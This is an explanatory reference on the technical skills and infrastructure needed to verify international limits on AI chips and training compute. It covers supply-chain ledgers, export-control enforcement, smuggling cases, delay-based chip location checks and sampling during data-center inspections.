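# Technical skills and infrastructure needed to verify limits on AI compute and training

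## What has to be checked, and how to tell rare skills from ordinary ones

Verification, in arms control and in proposals to govern artificial intelligence, means checking that the parties to an agreement do what they promised. Here, a country or company promises to limit how many specialised AI chips it holds, how large a model it trains, or what it runs on its machines. The party being checked is the *prover*, and the party that checks is the *verifier*. Under a treaty, the prover would usually be a state, which would have to answer for the companies on its territory. The verifier could be a rival state or an international body. Nuclear arms control has used both. American and Soviet inspectors visited each other's bases, and the International Atomic Energy Agency inspects nuclear sites around the world.

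An *AI chip* is a processor built for the arithmetic of training and running AI models, such as Nvidia's data center graphics processors (GPUs) or Google's tensor processing units (TPUs). Companies install these chips by the thousand in data centers, large buildings with heavy power and cooling supplies, and connect them with fast cables so that many chips can share one job. *Training* sets a model's weights, the numbers inside it, by running huge amounts of data through the model and adjusting the weights a little each time. *Inference* runs the finished model to produce output, such as an answer to a customer's question. Either kind of job is a *workload*. The same chips can do both, and the cabinets that hold them look much the same either way.

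The usual measure of a training run is its total number of *FLOP*, single arithmetic operations on a chip. The total follows from four quantities:

total FLOP = number of chips × top speed of each chip (FLOP per second) × share of that speed actually reached × seconds of running time

Ten thousand chips that can each perform 10^15 operations a second, running at 40% of that speed for 90 days, perform about 3 × 10^25 FLOP. Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024), in *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, put the most powerful systems of 2024 at roughly 10^25. Half as many chips would reach the same total in 180 days, so to work out the size of a run, the verifier has to know how many chips were used, how long they worked and on what. A hundred chips would need almost 25 years, which is why most proposals ignore small collections of hardware.

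Verification focuses on computing power because it is hard to hide and has few other uses. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) note in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* that electricity also powers the rest of the economy, and that stored data and algorithms take up hardly any space. Accounting for AI chips therefore intrudes less on unrelated activities than accounting for electricity, data or algorithms.

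### The kinds of limit

The crudest limits apply to equipment. An agreement could cap the number of chips a party owns, the computing capacity of a single data center, or the speed of the network inside it. A limit on training would cap the FLOP of any one run, or require a licence above some threshold. Limits on use are more specific about what the chips may do. They might allow inference but no training, inference only from models that have passed certain tests, or training only with agreed code and data. *AI Verification is needed for the US & China*, by the hardware engineering firm Amodo, gives all three as examples of claims that equipment now in development could check.

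The choice of rule changes how hard the verifier's job is. Lui (2026), in *Why we shouldn't go all-in for inference-only verification*, contrasts a rule that permits only inference with a cap on training FLOP. An inference-only rule could support a coordinated pause, since the verifier needs to establish that the monitored chips ran permitted models and nothing else. Lui argues that a cap is arguably harder to check but lets some training continue. Other rules that Baker and colleagues consider include tests for dangerous capabilities before wide release and restrictions on models specialised for military work. Although these rules look very different, they require much of the same work from the verifier, who must find out which models, data and code the chips handled and then run the relevant tests on them.

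Verifying that developers follow a rule does not show that the rule is worth having. A verifier might prove that a training run stayed under its cap even though the resulting model was dangerous. A fixed cap also becomes less effective over time, because chips get faster and better algorithms get more capability from each operation. Baker and colleagues conclude that no one could maintain a fixed limit indefinitely, and that verification is better suited to overseeing the most advanced systems while others prepare defences. The political debate has not yet settled on a rule. "Pacing" became the favoured word in 2026 for controlling the speed of AI development, but Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, complains that no one knows what it would mean in practice.

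As of December 2026, no international agreement with verified limits on AI chips or training is in force. The word "pacing" became common through "Pacing the Frontier", a statement of July 28, 2026, in which employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to build tools for slowing automated AI development if that became necessary. They did not ask for a slowdown now. *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, by the blogger thezvi, gives the number of signers as 1,224 and quotes endorsements from OpenAI and Anthropic. Experts told Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, that no company can credibly slow down alone and that the companies want a neutral party able to confirm that everyone has slowed. Diplomacy has made less progress. In September the United States and China announced a dialogue on the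 risks and benefits of AI and a channel for communicating about incidents, as quoted in ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). At talks in Shenzhen in November, President Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation, while President Xi wanted the technology kept under human control, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent then said that the two had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), but neither government has explained how that would work. Knowledge of how to check limits on computing therefore comes from design studies, small pilots, export enforcement and the record of arms control.

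### Four claims that must all be true

Checking would start from a *declaration*, the prover's own statement of its chips, sites and workloads. Existing AI rules in the European Union, the United States and China already rely on developers' reports about themselves. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025), a brief from its Scientific Advisory Board, warns that such reports do not replace outside oversight. A prover who intends to cheat can write a false declaration that appears to be in order.

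Baker and colleagues work out what the verifier would have to establish on top of it. Their framework comes down to four claims:

1. The declared uses are accurate. If a company declares a training run of a certain size on certain data, that run is what actually took place.
2. The declared uses are within the rules. A prover might truthfully declare a model that lacks a required approval, or a data set that contains forbidden biological sequences, and hope that nobody notices.
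3. The declared chips did no other large job. A company could report half of what a data center did last quarter and leave out the rest.
4. No large collection of undeclared chips exists, whether in a separate hidden site, in an unreported part of a known data center, or scattered over many small locations under one owner.

If all four claims are true, no large violation can have happened. Every large use of AI chips is either declared or undeclared. The first two claims rule out violations among the declared uses. A large undeclared use would have to run on either declared chips or hidden ones, and the other two claims rule out both possibilities.

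The framework also shows where a regime is weak. A rational cheat picks the route least likely to be discovered, so the chance of catching a violation is roughly the chance of detecting a breach of the worst-guarded claim. Suppose the verifier would detect a false declaration, a forbidden but declared use and a secret job on declared chips with 90% probability each, but a hidden data center with only 30%. The overall detection probability is then about 30%, and better logging on the declared chips will not raise it. Baker and colleagues note an exception for violations split into pieces, such as a forbidden run done half at a hidden site and half in part of a declared one. They suggest a buffer, such as setting the threshold for each claim at half the threshold for the agreement as a whole.

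"Large" in this scheme means the work of thousands of high-end chips over several months. Checking smaller amounts of computing would mean inspecting ordinary computer rooms and perhaps people's homes, and small violations would be hidden by measurement error. Baker and colleagues see excluding this smaller-scale computing partly as protection against government overreach. They also acknowledge that the exclusion leaves a risk, since a powerful model might do harm even when its owner runs it on few chips.

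For gathering the evidence they describe six *layers*. A layer is a family of similar methods that, fully developed, could cover all four claims without help from the others:

- security features inside the AI chips
- network taps, devices on data-center cables that record the traffic between machines
- analog sensors, such as power meters, combined with analysis of the declared work
- whistleblower programs
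- interviews with staff
- national intelligence activities

Having several layers helps because they fail for different reasons. If a state secretly alters its chips, the engineers who know about it could still reveal it. The three layers that rely on people could start soonest because they need little new technology, but nobody can say how well they would work against a government whose few accomplices are loyal and lie well. The three that rely on equipment promise closer measurement, but Baker and colleagues expect a determined prover to get around them until much more research, building and hostile testing has taken place. Secrecy also complicates all the technical work, because declarations of use would contain model weights, training data and code, which are an AI company's most valuable secrets. The verifier would have to test these without taking them away. Lists of who owns which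 chips, and where, are less sensitive, and sharing them has a precedent in the United States and the Soviet Union telling each other the locations of their nuclear weapon bases.

### Whose permission a method needs

Wasil and colleagues list ten methods for detecting unauthorized training runs or data centers, grouped by whose cooperation the verifier needs.

| Group | Cooperation needed | Methods |
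|---|---|---|
| No access | None from the suspected state | Satellite and other remote sensing, whistleblowers, energy monitoring, customs data, financial intelligence |
| Inspector access | The suspected state admits inspectors | Visits to data centers, chip factories and AI developers |
| Special hardware | Chip makers build in the necessary features | Automatic location tracking of chips, automatic reports of forbidden use |

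They call the no-access group "national technical means", an arms-control term that normally refers to a state's own satellites and signals intelligence, but they extend it to customs records and informants. The grouping is useful to a negotiator because it separates the methods a state can start using immediately from those it must first negotiate. Methods without access have gaps. For instance, a state can learn little from customs data about a country that makes its own chips. The table also understates how much the groups depend on one another. Wasil and colleagues note that inspectors in a data center could probably detect an unauthorized training run only if the chips kept some log of their activity, so inspections (the middle row) may require hardware from the bottom row.

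However, whether a check needs the suspected state's consent is a poor guide to how difficult it is. Comparing import records with declared purchases and monitoring officials through intercepted messages can both be done without consent, but much of the first is clerical work, while few people in the world can do the second. An inspectorate would need another way to sort the work when recruiting.

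### Three stages, three levels of skill

From here on, this reference applies its own test to each task, not an established standard. The test divides the task into three stages: designing the method, carrying it out, and judging anomalous results. It then identifies which of three groups could handle each stage.

*Ordinary staff* already work for customs services, inspectorates or audit firms and would need some weeks of training. *Technicians* are data-center, network and electrical workers an inspectorate could hire on the general market and train in months. *Specialists* have years of experience, which few people have, in chip security, cryptography, intelligence analysis or training the most advanced models.

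Whether police breath testing needs experts depends on the stage. To develop the breathalyzer, chemists and engineers had to find a sensor that turns the alcohol in a breath into an electric current, work out how breath alcohol relates to blood alcohol, and prove the device reliable enough for a court. A technician recalibrates it from time to time. The officer at the roadside needs only a short course, and no knowledge of electrochemistry, to fit a clean mouthpiece, tell the driver to blow and read the number. If the number is doubtful, for example because the driver may have just used mouthwash, the officer can wait 15 minutes and repeat the test. If the driver still disputes the result, a blood sample goes to a laboratory and a toxicologist gives an opinion.

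The division matters for staffing because demand for each kind of work grows differently. A small team can design a method once for every site, while the work of carrying it out grows with the number of sites and visits. The demand for expert judgment depends largely on how often a check gives a puzzling result. If inspectors make 1,000 checks a month and 1% remain unexplained, specialists receive ten cases. At 10% they receive a hundred, and a method that looked easy to run takes up much more of the time of the people who are hardest to find. Not every anomaly has to go straight to specialists. Baker and colleagues describe a series of responses that begins with a request for clarification and a focused investigation, then escalates through more intrusive checks to a temporary halt of the chips in question or partial penalties. Ordinary staff could send the request for clarification, but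 no technical expert could decide without the governments concerned that an odd power reading justifies shutting down a rival's data center.

In one respect, the breathalyzer comparison makes AI verification look easier than it is. A government that wanted to hide a training run might have laboratories, a state budget and several years to learn how to fool the device, none of which drivers have. Some specialists would therefore have to keep attacking the design after it was finished, for as long as the agreement lasted, to find ways of fooling it before the prover did.

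## Tracking chips from the factory to the buyer

An agreement to limit training is worth little if a party can hide several thousand AI chips in a secret data center. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, think tracking the chips themselves is more reliable than searching for hidden sites. Secret data centers may be hard to find, and developers are learning to spread one training run over many sites, whereas the chips all come from a narrow supply chain with few factories to watch. The verifier would use declarations, inspections and factory records to establish where the chips are on a starting date, then keep track of each one. The first inventory would be laborious because owners have already installed millions of chips, and any mistake in it would remain in the records for years.

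The closest thing to a trial of chip tracking is the US export control system, which has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since 2022. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) enforces the controls. Its experience only partly applies to a treaty, because BIS follows American-designed chips to foreign buyers and has no right to count what Chinese factories produce. A treaty verifier would need that right. It might also face a government with its own chip industry, which has more ways to cheat than a smuggling ring.

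### The records at each link

Companies and customs services already keep records of chips, mostly to get paid or to collect duty. The verifier's basic method is to compare different parties' records of the same chips.

| Link | Main record | Who holds it | What to compare it with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wafer production | Wafers finished, share of chips that pass testing | Chip factory | Chip designer's orders and payments |
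| Packaging and memory | Chips packaged, memory stacks used | Packaging company | Factory's shipments, memory makers' deliveries |
| Sale | Invoices with serial numbers | Chip designer or server maker | Packaging company's output, buyer's accounts |
| Export | Export declaration, licence if needed | Exporter and its government | Invoice, carrier's documents |
| Customs | Import entry | Importing country's customs service | Export declaration |
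| Resale | Contract, new owner's declaration | Reseller and buyer | Serial numbers from the original sale |
| Installation | Equipment register | Data-center operator | Delivery notes, inspectors' count |
| Scrapping | Destruction certificate | Recycler | Operator's equipment register |

The chain starts in a *fab*, a factory that prints processors onto silicon wafers 30 centimetres across. A wafer has room for roughly 60 of the largest AI processors, some of which are defective. Inspectors can count wafers fairly easily because they travel through the fab in sealed carriers of 25. The *yield*, the share of chips that pass testing, is much harder to check. Suppose a fab finishes 10,000 wafers in a year, holding 600,000 processors. At a yield of 70%, 420,000 of them work. If the fab reports 67%, 18,000 working chips are missing from its accounts before any have been sold. Designers also sell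 partly defective processors with the faulty sections switched off, so the yield depends on how many flaws a designer will accept. An auditor can check the multiplication, but judging whether 67% is believable for that design in that fab takes an engineer who knows the manufacturing process.

Memory deliveries to the packaging company, the next link in the chain, provide an independent check on the fab's count. The packaging company joins each processor to several stacks of high-bandwidth memory, a fast type of memory that only a handful of companies make. If a design uses six stacks, the 402,000 chips that the fab reports need about 2.41 million. The 18,000 hidden chips would need another 108,000, which would appear in the memory makers' delivery records. The packaging company would then have to show that the extra stacks were in its warehouse or had been thrown away. To keep the chips hidden,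 the fab would need help from the packaging company and probably from a memory supplier. The comparison gives much less assurance in a country where the government controls all three companies.

Once chips are sold, serial numbers matter more than totals. Server makers commonly install chips in groups of eight, so the verifier needs their lists of which chips went into which server. When a shipment crosses a border, the exporting and importing countries each record it. Their records often disagree even when nobody has cheated, because a shipment can leave in December and arrive in January, or the two customs services can classify it differently. An auditor would look for a shipment that left for Malaysia and never arrived, or one that arrived and went straight on to Hong Kong.

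Chips are easiest to lose track of at resale, because a reseller may close down and its records may be lost. At installation, inspectors can compare the operator's register with the machines in the building as part of inspecting declared sites. Scrapping needs careful checks despite the low value of scrapped chips, because an owner could report working chips as destroyed and sell them. A signed destruction certificate does not prove that the chips were destroyed, so inspectors could read the serial numbers of a random batch and watch it being shredded.

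### A ledger with a gap

Together, these records form a ledger. The one below uses invented numbers and covers one chip model for one year. It starts with the 420,000 good processors from the example above, 10,000 of which were ruined in packaging.

| Entry | Chips |
|---|---|
| Packaged and tested | 410,000 |
| Still in the designer's stock | −10,000 |
| **Sold** | **400,000** |
| Declared by owners as installed | −372,000 |
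| Declared in warehouses or in transit | −14,000 |
| Scrapped, with certificates | −6,000 |
| **Unexplained** | **8,000** |

The gap is serious, even though it is 2% of sales and many businesses would tolerate that in a stock count. With the same chip speed and running time as the earlier 10,000-chip example, these 8,000 chips would perform about 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP, more than Wasil and colleagues' figure for the most powerful systems of 2024.

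An auditor would work through the missing serial numbers and might find that 4,500 belong to warranty replacements that the designer recorded as new sales, and another 1,700 to chips whose owners reported for the wrong quarter. The last record of the remaining 1,800 might be an invoice to a reseller that no longer exists. This clerical work would leave investigators with a manageable number of chips to trace and a company name to start from.

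A ledger can also balance even when its entries are false. Had the fab reported only 402,000 good processors, the first line would have left out the 18,000 hidden chips, and no later entry would have revealed them. An owner might also keep declaring chips that it has secretly sold. Verifiers therefore need to do some physical checks in the fab and the data center as well as compare records.

### What exporters and factories must already supply

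Since November 19, 2026, the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) rule *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) has required a licence to send advanced AI chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where BIS sees an unusually high risk that buyers will pass them on. Companies with a US headquarters or a US parent are exempt from this requirement if the exporter reports the transaction.

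The rule also covers remote use of chips that stay in permitted countries. A Chinese company can rent a data center in Malaysia over the internet while the chips remain at the location listed in their export papers. Exporters now need a licence if they know that a data center will supply significant computing power to companies headquartered in China, Macau or other countries under a US arms embargo. The threshold is a total processing performance of 12 million, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). That measure multiplies a chip's speed by the length in bits of the numbers it works on, and 12 million corresponds to about 760 of Nvidia's H100 chips. Linked data centers that share work count together. The requirement also applies if a data center takes on such a customer after the chips have arrived, so its operator has to keep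 checking who its customers are and who owns them.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) also sets out how fabs and packaging companies should examine the companies that order advanced chips. If the chip's designer lacks approved or authorized status, the factory must presume that an advanced processor is a controlled data-center chip until evidence shows otherwise. According to Morrison Foerster, the November rule leaves fewer ways to overcome that presumption. The customer's identity matters this early because a fab could report its output accurately but list a front company as the buyer. Huawei allegedly used front companies to obtain more than 2 million chips from the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC, according to CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership*.

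Authorities could ask exporters to check buyers more thoroughly. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar, 2026), a report from the think tank IAPS, collects checks that could start within about a year. Before a sale, exporters could use specialised software to search company registers and other public filings for a hidden owner. They could also compare the buyer's declared use with its known line of business, and question an order such as 2,000 AI chips for a small furniture importer. This screening happens once, before export, so it cannot show what the buyer does a year later. Avellar would let BIS, the exporter or an accredited private auditor carry out the checks, though no accreditation system for such auditors exists yet.

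Per-firm thresholds are hard to police by any of these means. The AI Diffusion Rule, which the US government issued in January 2025 and never enforced, would have let a firm in many countries receive up to 1,700 H100-class chips a year without a licence. rebuilding.tech's *Conditional Export Controls on AI Chips* points out that this exception had no country-wide limit, so ten shell companies, each with valid paperwork, could have bought 17,000 chips. BIS formally rescinded the rule in November 2026.

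### The officers who go and look

BIS sends an officer on an *end-use check* to find out whether a buyer abroad still has the goods. The officer visits the address on the licence or shipping papers, asks to see the equipment, compares its serial numbers with the invoice and asks what the equipment does. According to the text of a bill on congress.wiki, there were more than 1,400 such checks in 60 countries in fiscal 2024, covering every kind of controlled export, from machine tools to aircraft parts. BIS processed over 45,000 licence applications that year, about 32 for every check.

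BIS had only 11 export control officers abroad to do this work as of 2025 (congress.wiki, 2025), or 12 (Axios, *BIS head defends budget hike request*, 2025). At one point a single officer covered all of Southeast Asia and Australia, according to the Heritage Foundation's *The $122 Million That Can Protect America's Technological Edge*. If 11 officers shared 1,400 checks, each made about 127 a year, or one every two working days, in addition to traveling and writing reports.

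By July 2026, BIS had 25 enforcement officials overseas and wanted 65, its head told Congress. *FY27 BIS Budget* (Kessler, 2026) asks to raise the enforcement unit's funding from $122 million to $301 million and its positions from 299 to 669, because its staff had more cases and leads than they could handle. The request for BIS as a whole is $450 million, up from $235 million in fiscal 2026, according to Mondaq's *BIS Seeks Significant Funding Increase for FY 2027*. The Senate's spending bill would provide $414.2 million, according to the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies, 2027*.

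At the old rate, 65 officers could make about 8,300 checks a year, but more officers would not give the agency better tools. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Supporting the Bureau of Industry and Security* described agents relying on web searches and giant spreadsheets, which are a poor way to follow hundreds of thousands of serial numbers through several owners. GAO, Congress's audit office, also found in 2025 that BIS had no long-term plan for the staff it would need.

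### What the smuggling cases revealed

Nobody knows how many restricted chips have reached China. The best recent public evidence comes from C4ADS (2026), a nonprofit that traces illicit trade through public records. It found Chinese procurement notices showing that universities and research institutes bought at least 56 restricted Nvidia chips for $1.7 million between July 2025 and January 2026. The sellers were companies without official credentials, and the chips were items within much larger contracts. C4ADS also used Southeast Asian trade data to identify 50 shipments, worth about $13.4 million, that went to Hong Kong and mainland China through Vietnam, India and Malaysia between 2023 and 2025.

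Those amounts are small. The universities paid about $30,000 a chip, so an average shipment of $268,000 would hold about nine chips, roughly one server. All 50 shipments together would hold fewer than 500, far below the thousands that would make a large violation under Baker and colleagues' scheme. C4ADS counted only chips that the documents named, so the real traffic is almost certainly bigger. Analysts can use public records to find smugglers who name the chips on the form, but those who write "computer parts" instead won't appear in the sample.

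The cases that would matter to a treaty involve ownership on a much larger scale. US prosecutors have charged three people in a scheme to divert servers with advanced chips through Southeast Asia, a scheme Kessler valued at several billion dollars. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *FY27 BIS PBR Funding Letter* (2026) describes how diversion networks use shell companies and middlemen in countries with little capacity to enforce the rules. C4ADS examined Megaspeed, a Singapore company that reportedly imported $4.6 billion of Nvidia hardware from 2022 to 2025, and found that its ultimate owners may have ties to China. Johnson (2026), in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, cites reports of $12 billion in deals between Megaspeed and Nvidia and says some of the chips may have gone to China, though neither dollar figure shows how many did.

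The two Megaspeed figures can't be compared directly. One covers imports over four years and the other covers deals, which may include goods not yet delivered, so the $7.4 billion difference between them is meaningless. Before comparing two records, an auditor has to make sure that they cover the same goods, over the same period, at the same stage of the sale.

### What a customs officer has to recognise

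Most AI chips cross borders on circuit boards or inside servers, so customs officers rarely see a bare chip. Some boards look much like the graphics cards in gaming computers. A server with eight H100-class chips is easier to notice because it weighs about 130 kilograms and its chips alone cost about $240,000 at the price the Chinese universities paid.

The paperwork carries two codes that officers can confuse. The tariff code determines the duty and identifies the type of product, so an AI server and an ordinary office server can share one. The export control number depends on performance. In the US system, 3A090 covers the chips and 4A090 covers computers that contain them, but Morrison Foerster notes that the November rule also applies to items such as 5A992.z. The .z suffix marks goods that belong mainly to another category, in this case information security, but also contain controlled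 computing power. An officer who checked only for 3A090 would miss these goods.

The officer has to find the model number on the label, look it up in a current list, and compare the declared weight and value with what such a machine normally weighs and costs. If a box of "used computer parts" weighs 130 kilograms and the owner has insured it for $300,000, the officer should open it. The officer doesn't need to know how a processor works, so a few weeks of training would be enough, with a specialist on call for unfamiliar equipment.

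Software can take over much of the sorting. A language model can check every declaration, whereas a human officer has time for only a few. It can read product descriptions in any major language, suggest the likely codes and flag a price that does not fit. But the software relies on what the exporter wrote, so a smuggler who copies the description, weight and price of an ordinary server will get past it. Only weighing, scanning or opening the box will then reveal the difference. US authorities have also hidden tracking devices in shipments they considered likely to be diverted, according to a Reuters report in SiliconANGLE's *US government placing trackers in AI server shipments* (2025). This requires covert access to the cargo and suits criminal investigations better than routine checks under a treaty.

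### Asking a chip to prove where it is

After delivery, an inspector can visit, but visits are slow and expensive. The main alternative is to measure how long a chip takes to answer a message. Satellite positioning is a poor substitute, because its signals often fail to get through data-center walls and an owner can fake them, as AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* explains. The timing method works in four steps:

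1. A *landmark*, a trusted server at a known location, sends the chip a random number that nobody could have predicted.
2. The chip signs the number with its *private key*, a secret that should never leave the chip.
3. The landmark receives the reply and notes how much time has passed.
4. The landmark checks the signature against the chip's public key, which sits in a central register. The public key is enough to recognise a genuine signature but not to produce one.

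The elapsed time sets a limit on the distance:

greatest possible distance = signal speed × round-trip time ÷ 2

Signals travel through optical fiber at about 200,000 kilometres a second. If the reply arrives after 10 milliseconds, the chip can be at most 200,000 × 0.010 ÷ 2 = 1,000 kilometres away. Suppose the landmark is in Kuala Lumpur and, according to its papers, the chip is too. Hong Kong is about 2,500 kilometres away, so a reply from there would take at least 25 milliseconds. A 10-millisecond reply therefore rules out Hong Kong, but it does not distinguish Kuala Lumpur from Singapore, 300 kilometres away. A cautious verifier would use the speed of light in air, 300,000 kilometres a second, in case the owner has built a radio link. That raises the limit to 1,500 kilometres, which still excludes China.

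The method is hard to cheat because a chip's owner can delay a reply but cannot send it faster than light. A delay makes the chip appear farther away, which invites questions. This protection applies only to the chip's maximum possible distance. Ordinary methods of locating a computer from network delays try to estimate its actual position, and *BFT-PoLoc* (2024) notes that they are built to handle random noise and fail badly against deliberate tampering. It proposes signing the measurements and combining them in a way that tolerates a large share of dishonest participants.

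The check can fail near a border even when everyone is honest. Hanoi is about 140 kilometres from the Chinese border. To rule out China, a landmark in Hanoi would have to receive the chip's reply within 1.4 milliseconds, including the time the chip takes to sign it. Busy networks also slow replies, and a slow reply doesn't show whether the chip is near or far. The verifier can send many messages and use the fastest reply, because one fast reply is enough to limit how far away the chip can be.

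### What the 2026 studies concluded

The most thorough assessment so far is *Tracking AI Chips*, published in September 2026 by CSET, a research center at Georgetown University. Feldgoise, Miller and Dohmen compared tracking methods by whether others could verify the result, how accurate and secure they were, and how easily a regulator could repeat them. They favoured timing checks through one central system, with physical inspections to follow up suspicious results, over other ways of locating chips remotely, inventory software, video inspections and having owners mail in their hardware. Timing checks also become cheaper than physical inspections as the number of chips grows.

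CSET endorses the system with reservations. The system would produce leads and make smuggling more expensive, at a cost that CSET calls feasible but "non-trivial". It would also have significant shortcomings, which CSET thinks supporters have neglected. An earlier report, IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips*, was more optimistic and put the cost of a purely software-based scheme at under $1 million to set up and run for several years. That estimate doesn't cover the yearly salaries of the inspectors CSET wants to back up the software.

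Who runs the system matters as much as the timing. CSET would make one body responsible for knowing where each chip should be, however many times it changes hands. Otherwise, after each sale, the seller and the buyer might each assume that the other is reporting. A certified third party would operate the landmarks, since a chip maker has little incentive to find smugglers among its own customers. CSET suggests letting companies choose and test their own methods before BIS settles on any requirement. Avellar recommends using the timing check first, then video or a visit if something looks wrong. Video is cheaper than a visit but easier to fake, and an owner could now generate the whole feed with AI.

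Chip makers already have much of the technology. Developers have demonstrated the timing check on Nvidia's H100, according to Heritage Foundation's *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem*, and advanced chips have a security feature that proves their identity to a remote computer. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* reports that Nvidia says its GPUs can gather the necessary data. The Chip Security Act, introduced in the Senate in May 2025, would require some form of location check for exported AI chips, but CSET was still treating such a mandate as an open choice in September 2026. A demonstration with a cooperative owner also doesn't show that the check would work for years on chips whose owners want to cheat.

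The simplest way to evade a location check would be to unplug the network cable. A chip in an isolated military data center cannot respond to landmark servers, so the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, a campaign group that supports the Chip Security Act, points to periodic on-site audits for offline sites. The check also provides little information about chips that are still on a ship or in a warehouse, as Avellar notes. Semiconductor Engineering's *Location Verification Becomes Much Bigger Concern For Chips* describes one alternative, in which neighbouring machines confirm one another's presence. A thief would then have to move the whole group, but a state could keep the group intact by relocating the entire data center.

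The most fundamental objection to location tracking is that a chip's location does not reveal its user. Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* gives the example of a GPU in Singapore that might serve an American cloud company or a middleman with ties to China. The objection is sound, and the November rule on remote access reflects it. But it matters less under a treaty, where the verifier needs to know where the chips are so that it can check by other means what they are doing. A chip that has left its declared site is then a problem regardless of who rents it.

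### Dividing the labor

Most of the people this work needs already have jobs in audit firms and customs services. Once there is a common format for serial numbers and reporting dates, ordinary staff can match the lists, chase late declarations and watch a recycler at work. They can also make most end-use visits, which mainly involve finding a machine and reading its label. BIS plans a similar mix of staff, with Kessler requesting 370 more enforcement positions and 38 posts for specialised engineers and technical experts. Technicians could run the landmark servers and keep their clocks accurate.

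Working out a fab's true output requires an engineer with years of experience in chip manufacturing. The engineer would compare the reported yield with test data, the size of the chip and the yields of similar designs, and would know which explanations for a month of low yield are plausible. Because so few fabs make advanced chips, a small team might cover them all. Recruiting the team would still be hard, because its members would have to be acceptable to both governments, and most people with current knowledge work for the companies under inspection or their competitors.

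Protecting the signing key requires a different kind of specialist, chip-security engineers, who would have to design its storage, try to break that storage in a laboratory and examine suspect chips taken from the field. Scher and Thiergart identify theft of the key as the main security problem, because whoever extracts it can make the chip appear to be anywhere. An owner could ship the real chip abroad and leave a cheap computer with a copy of the key at the declared site, where it would answer every message on time. Simple software will detect the duplicate if both machines answer from distant places at once, but if the smuggled chip stays silent, only a visit will reveal that the rack holds the wrong machine.

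A timing system that checks the 372,000 installed chips in the ledger once a week and wrongly flags one in a thousand would produce about 19,000 false alarms a year. That is more than twice the 8,300 visits that 65 officers could make. Many alarms would share a cause, such as a broken router at one data center, and a technician could clear hundreds of them with a phone call and a second round of messages. The officers could then visit the sites where chips still fail to respond in time.

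## Inspecting a declared data center

A timing check can suggest that a chip has left its declared site, but confirming this requires a visit. Inspectors need to determine whether the chips on the prover's list are in the building and whether the building holds any chips that are not on the list. These tasks need different methods, because a prover could pass every check for missing chips while hiding thousands of extra ones.

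Nobody has inspected a data center under an AI treaty, so the procedure has to come from arms control. Under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987, the United States and the Soviet Union gave up ground-launched missiles with ranges between battlefield and intercontinental, and sent inspectors to each other's bases and factories to check. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, works out how inspectors could adapt nuclear methods to AI chips. He finds that nuclear inspectors rely heavily on simple actions, such as looking, counting, measuring with a tape and tipping a can of nuclear material to test its weight.

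### Arriving with little warning

The INF inspection rules, which the Federation of American Scientists reproduces, left the host little time to hide anything. For several types of visit, the inspectors named the site only at their point of entry into the country, and the host then had nine hours to get them there. Under the same rule, a prover with 5,000 undeclared chips at the named site would have nine hours to remove about 625 eight-chip servers, weighing some 80 tonnes.

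When the team reached the site, an escort told the team leader how many missiles and launchers were there and handed over a diagram of their locations. At a data center, the operator would hand over a list of each chip's serial number, server and rack, a floor plan, and diagrams of the power and network cables. The operator should sign the list before the inspectors choose what to check, so that it can't change an entry afterwards. Baker also suggests making sites keep each chip for a minimum period after delivery. Otherwise, the operator could explain any missing chip by saying it had been shipped the day before.

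The inspectors then compare the building with the plan. If the outside wall is 120 metres long and the rooms along it add up to 108, the operator has to explain the missing 12 metres. Thick walls and cable shafts may account for some of the gap, but it could also hold several rows of racks. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) makes similar checks at nuclear sites with simple measuring tools and satellite images, and sometimes with equipment that can detect underground rooms nearby. It also visits during construction, when a hidden room is easier to see.

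Meanwhile, other inspectors watch the exits of the building and of each room to keep staff from moving undeclared servers from a room awaiting inspection to one already inspected.

### Drawing the sample

Opening every server would take too long, so the inspectors draw serial numbers at random from the signed list and ask to see those chips. If *f* is the share of declared chips that are missing and *n* is the number of chips checked, the probability of finding at least one missing chip is:

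P = 1 − (1 − f)^n

If a fraction *f* of the declared chips is missing, each check has a probability of 1 − *f* of landing on a chip that is present, and the probability that all *n* checks land on present chips is (1 − *f*)^*n*. If 1,000 of 100,000 declared chips are missing, or 1%, then 299 checks have a 95% chance of finding at least one missing chip. If only 100 are missing, or 0.1%, the same confidence takes about 3,000 checks.

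The formula does not depend on the size of the site, so the same 299 checks would find a 1% shortfall just as reliably among a million chips. But that shortfall would be 10,000 chips, enough for a very large training run. A verifier who wants to detect the loss of a fixed number of chips therefore has to check more chips as the total grows.

A prover could also spread the theft by taking 100 chips from each of 100 sites that hold 100,000. At any one site, 299 checks would have only a 26% chance of finding a missing chip. But inspectors would expect to find about 30 missing chips across all 100 sites, so the inspectorate should combine the results before dismissing any missing chip as an isolated mistake.

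Some discrepancies between the operator's list and the chips on site will be mistakes. A technician may replace a failed chip on Friday and update the list on Monday. If 0.2% of the entries are wrong for reasons like this, a sample of 3,000 will contain about six discrepancies at an honest site. The parties would have to agree in advance how many discrepancies call for a larger sample, and how long the operator has to find a chip or produce its paperwork.

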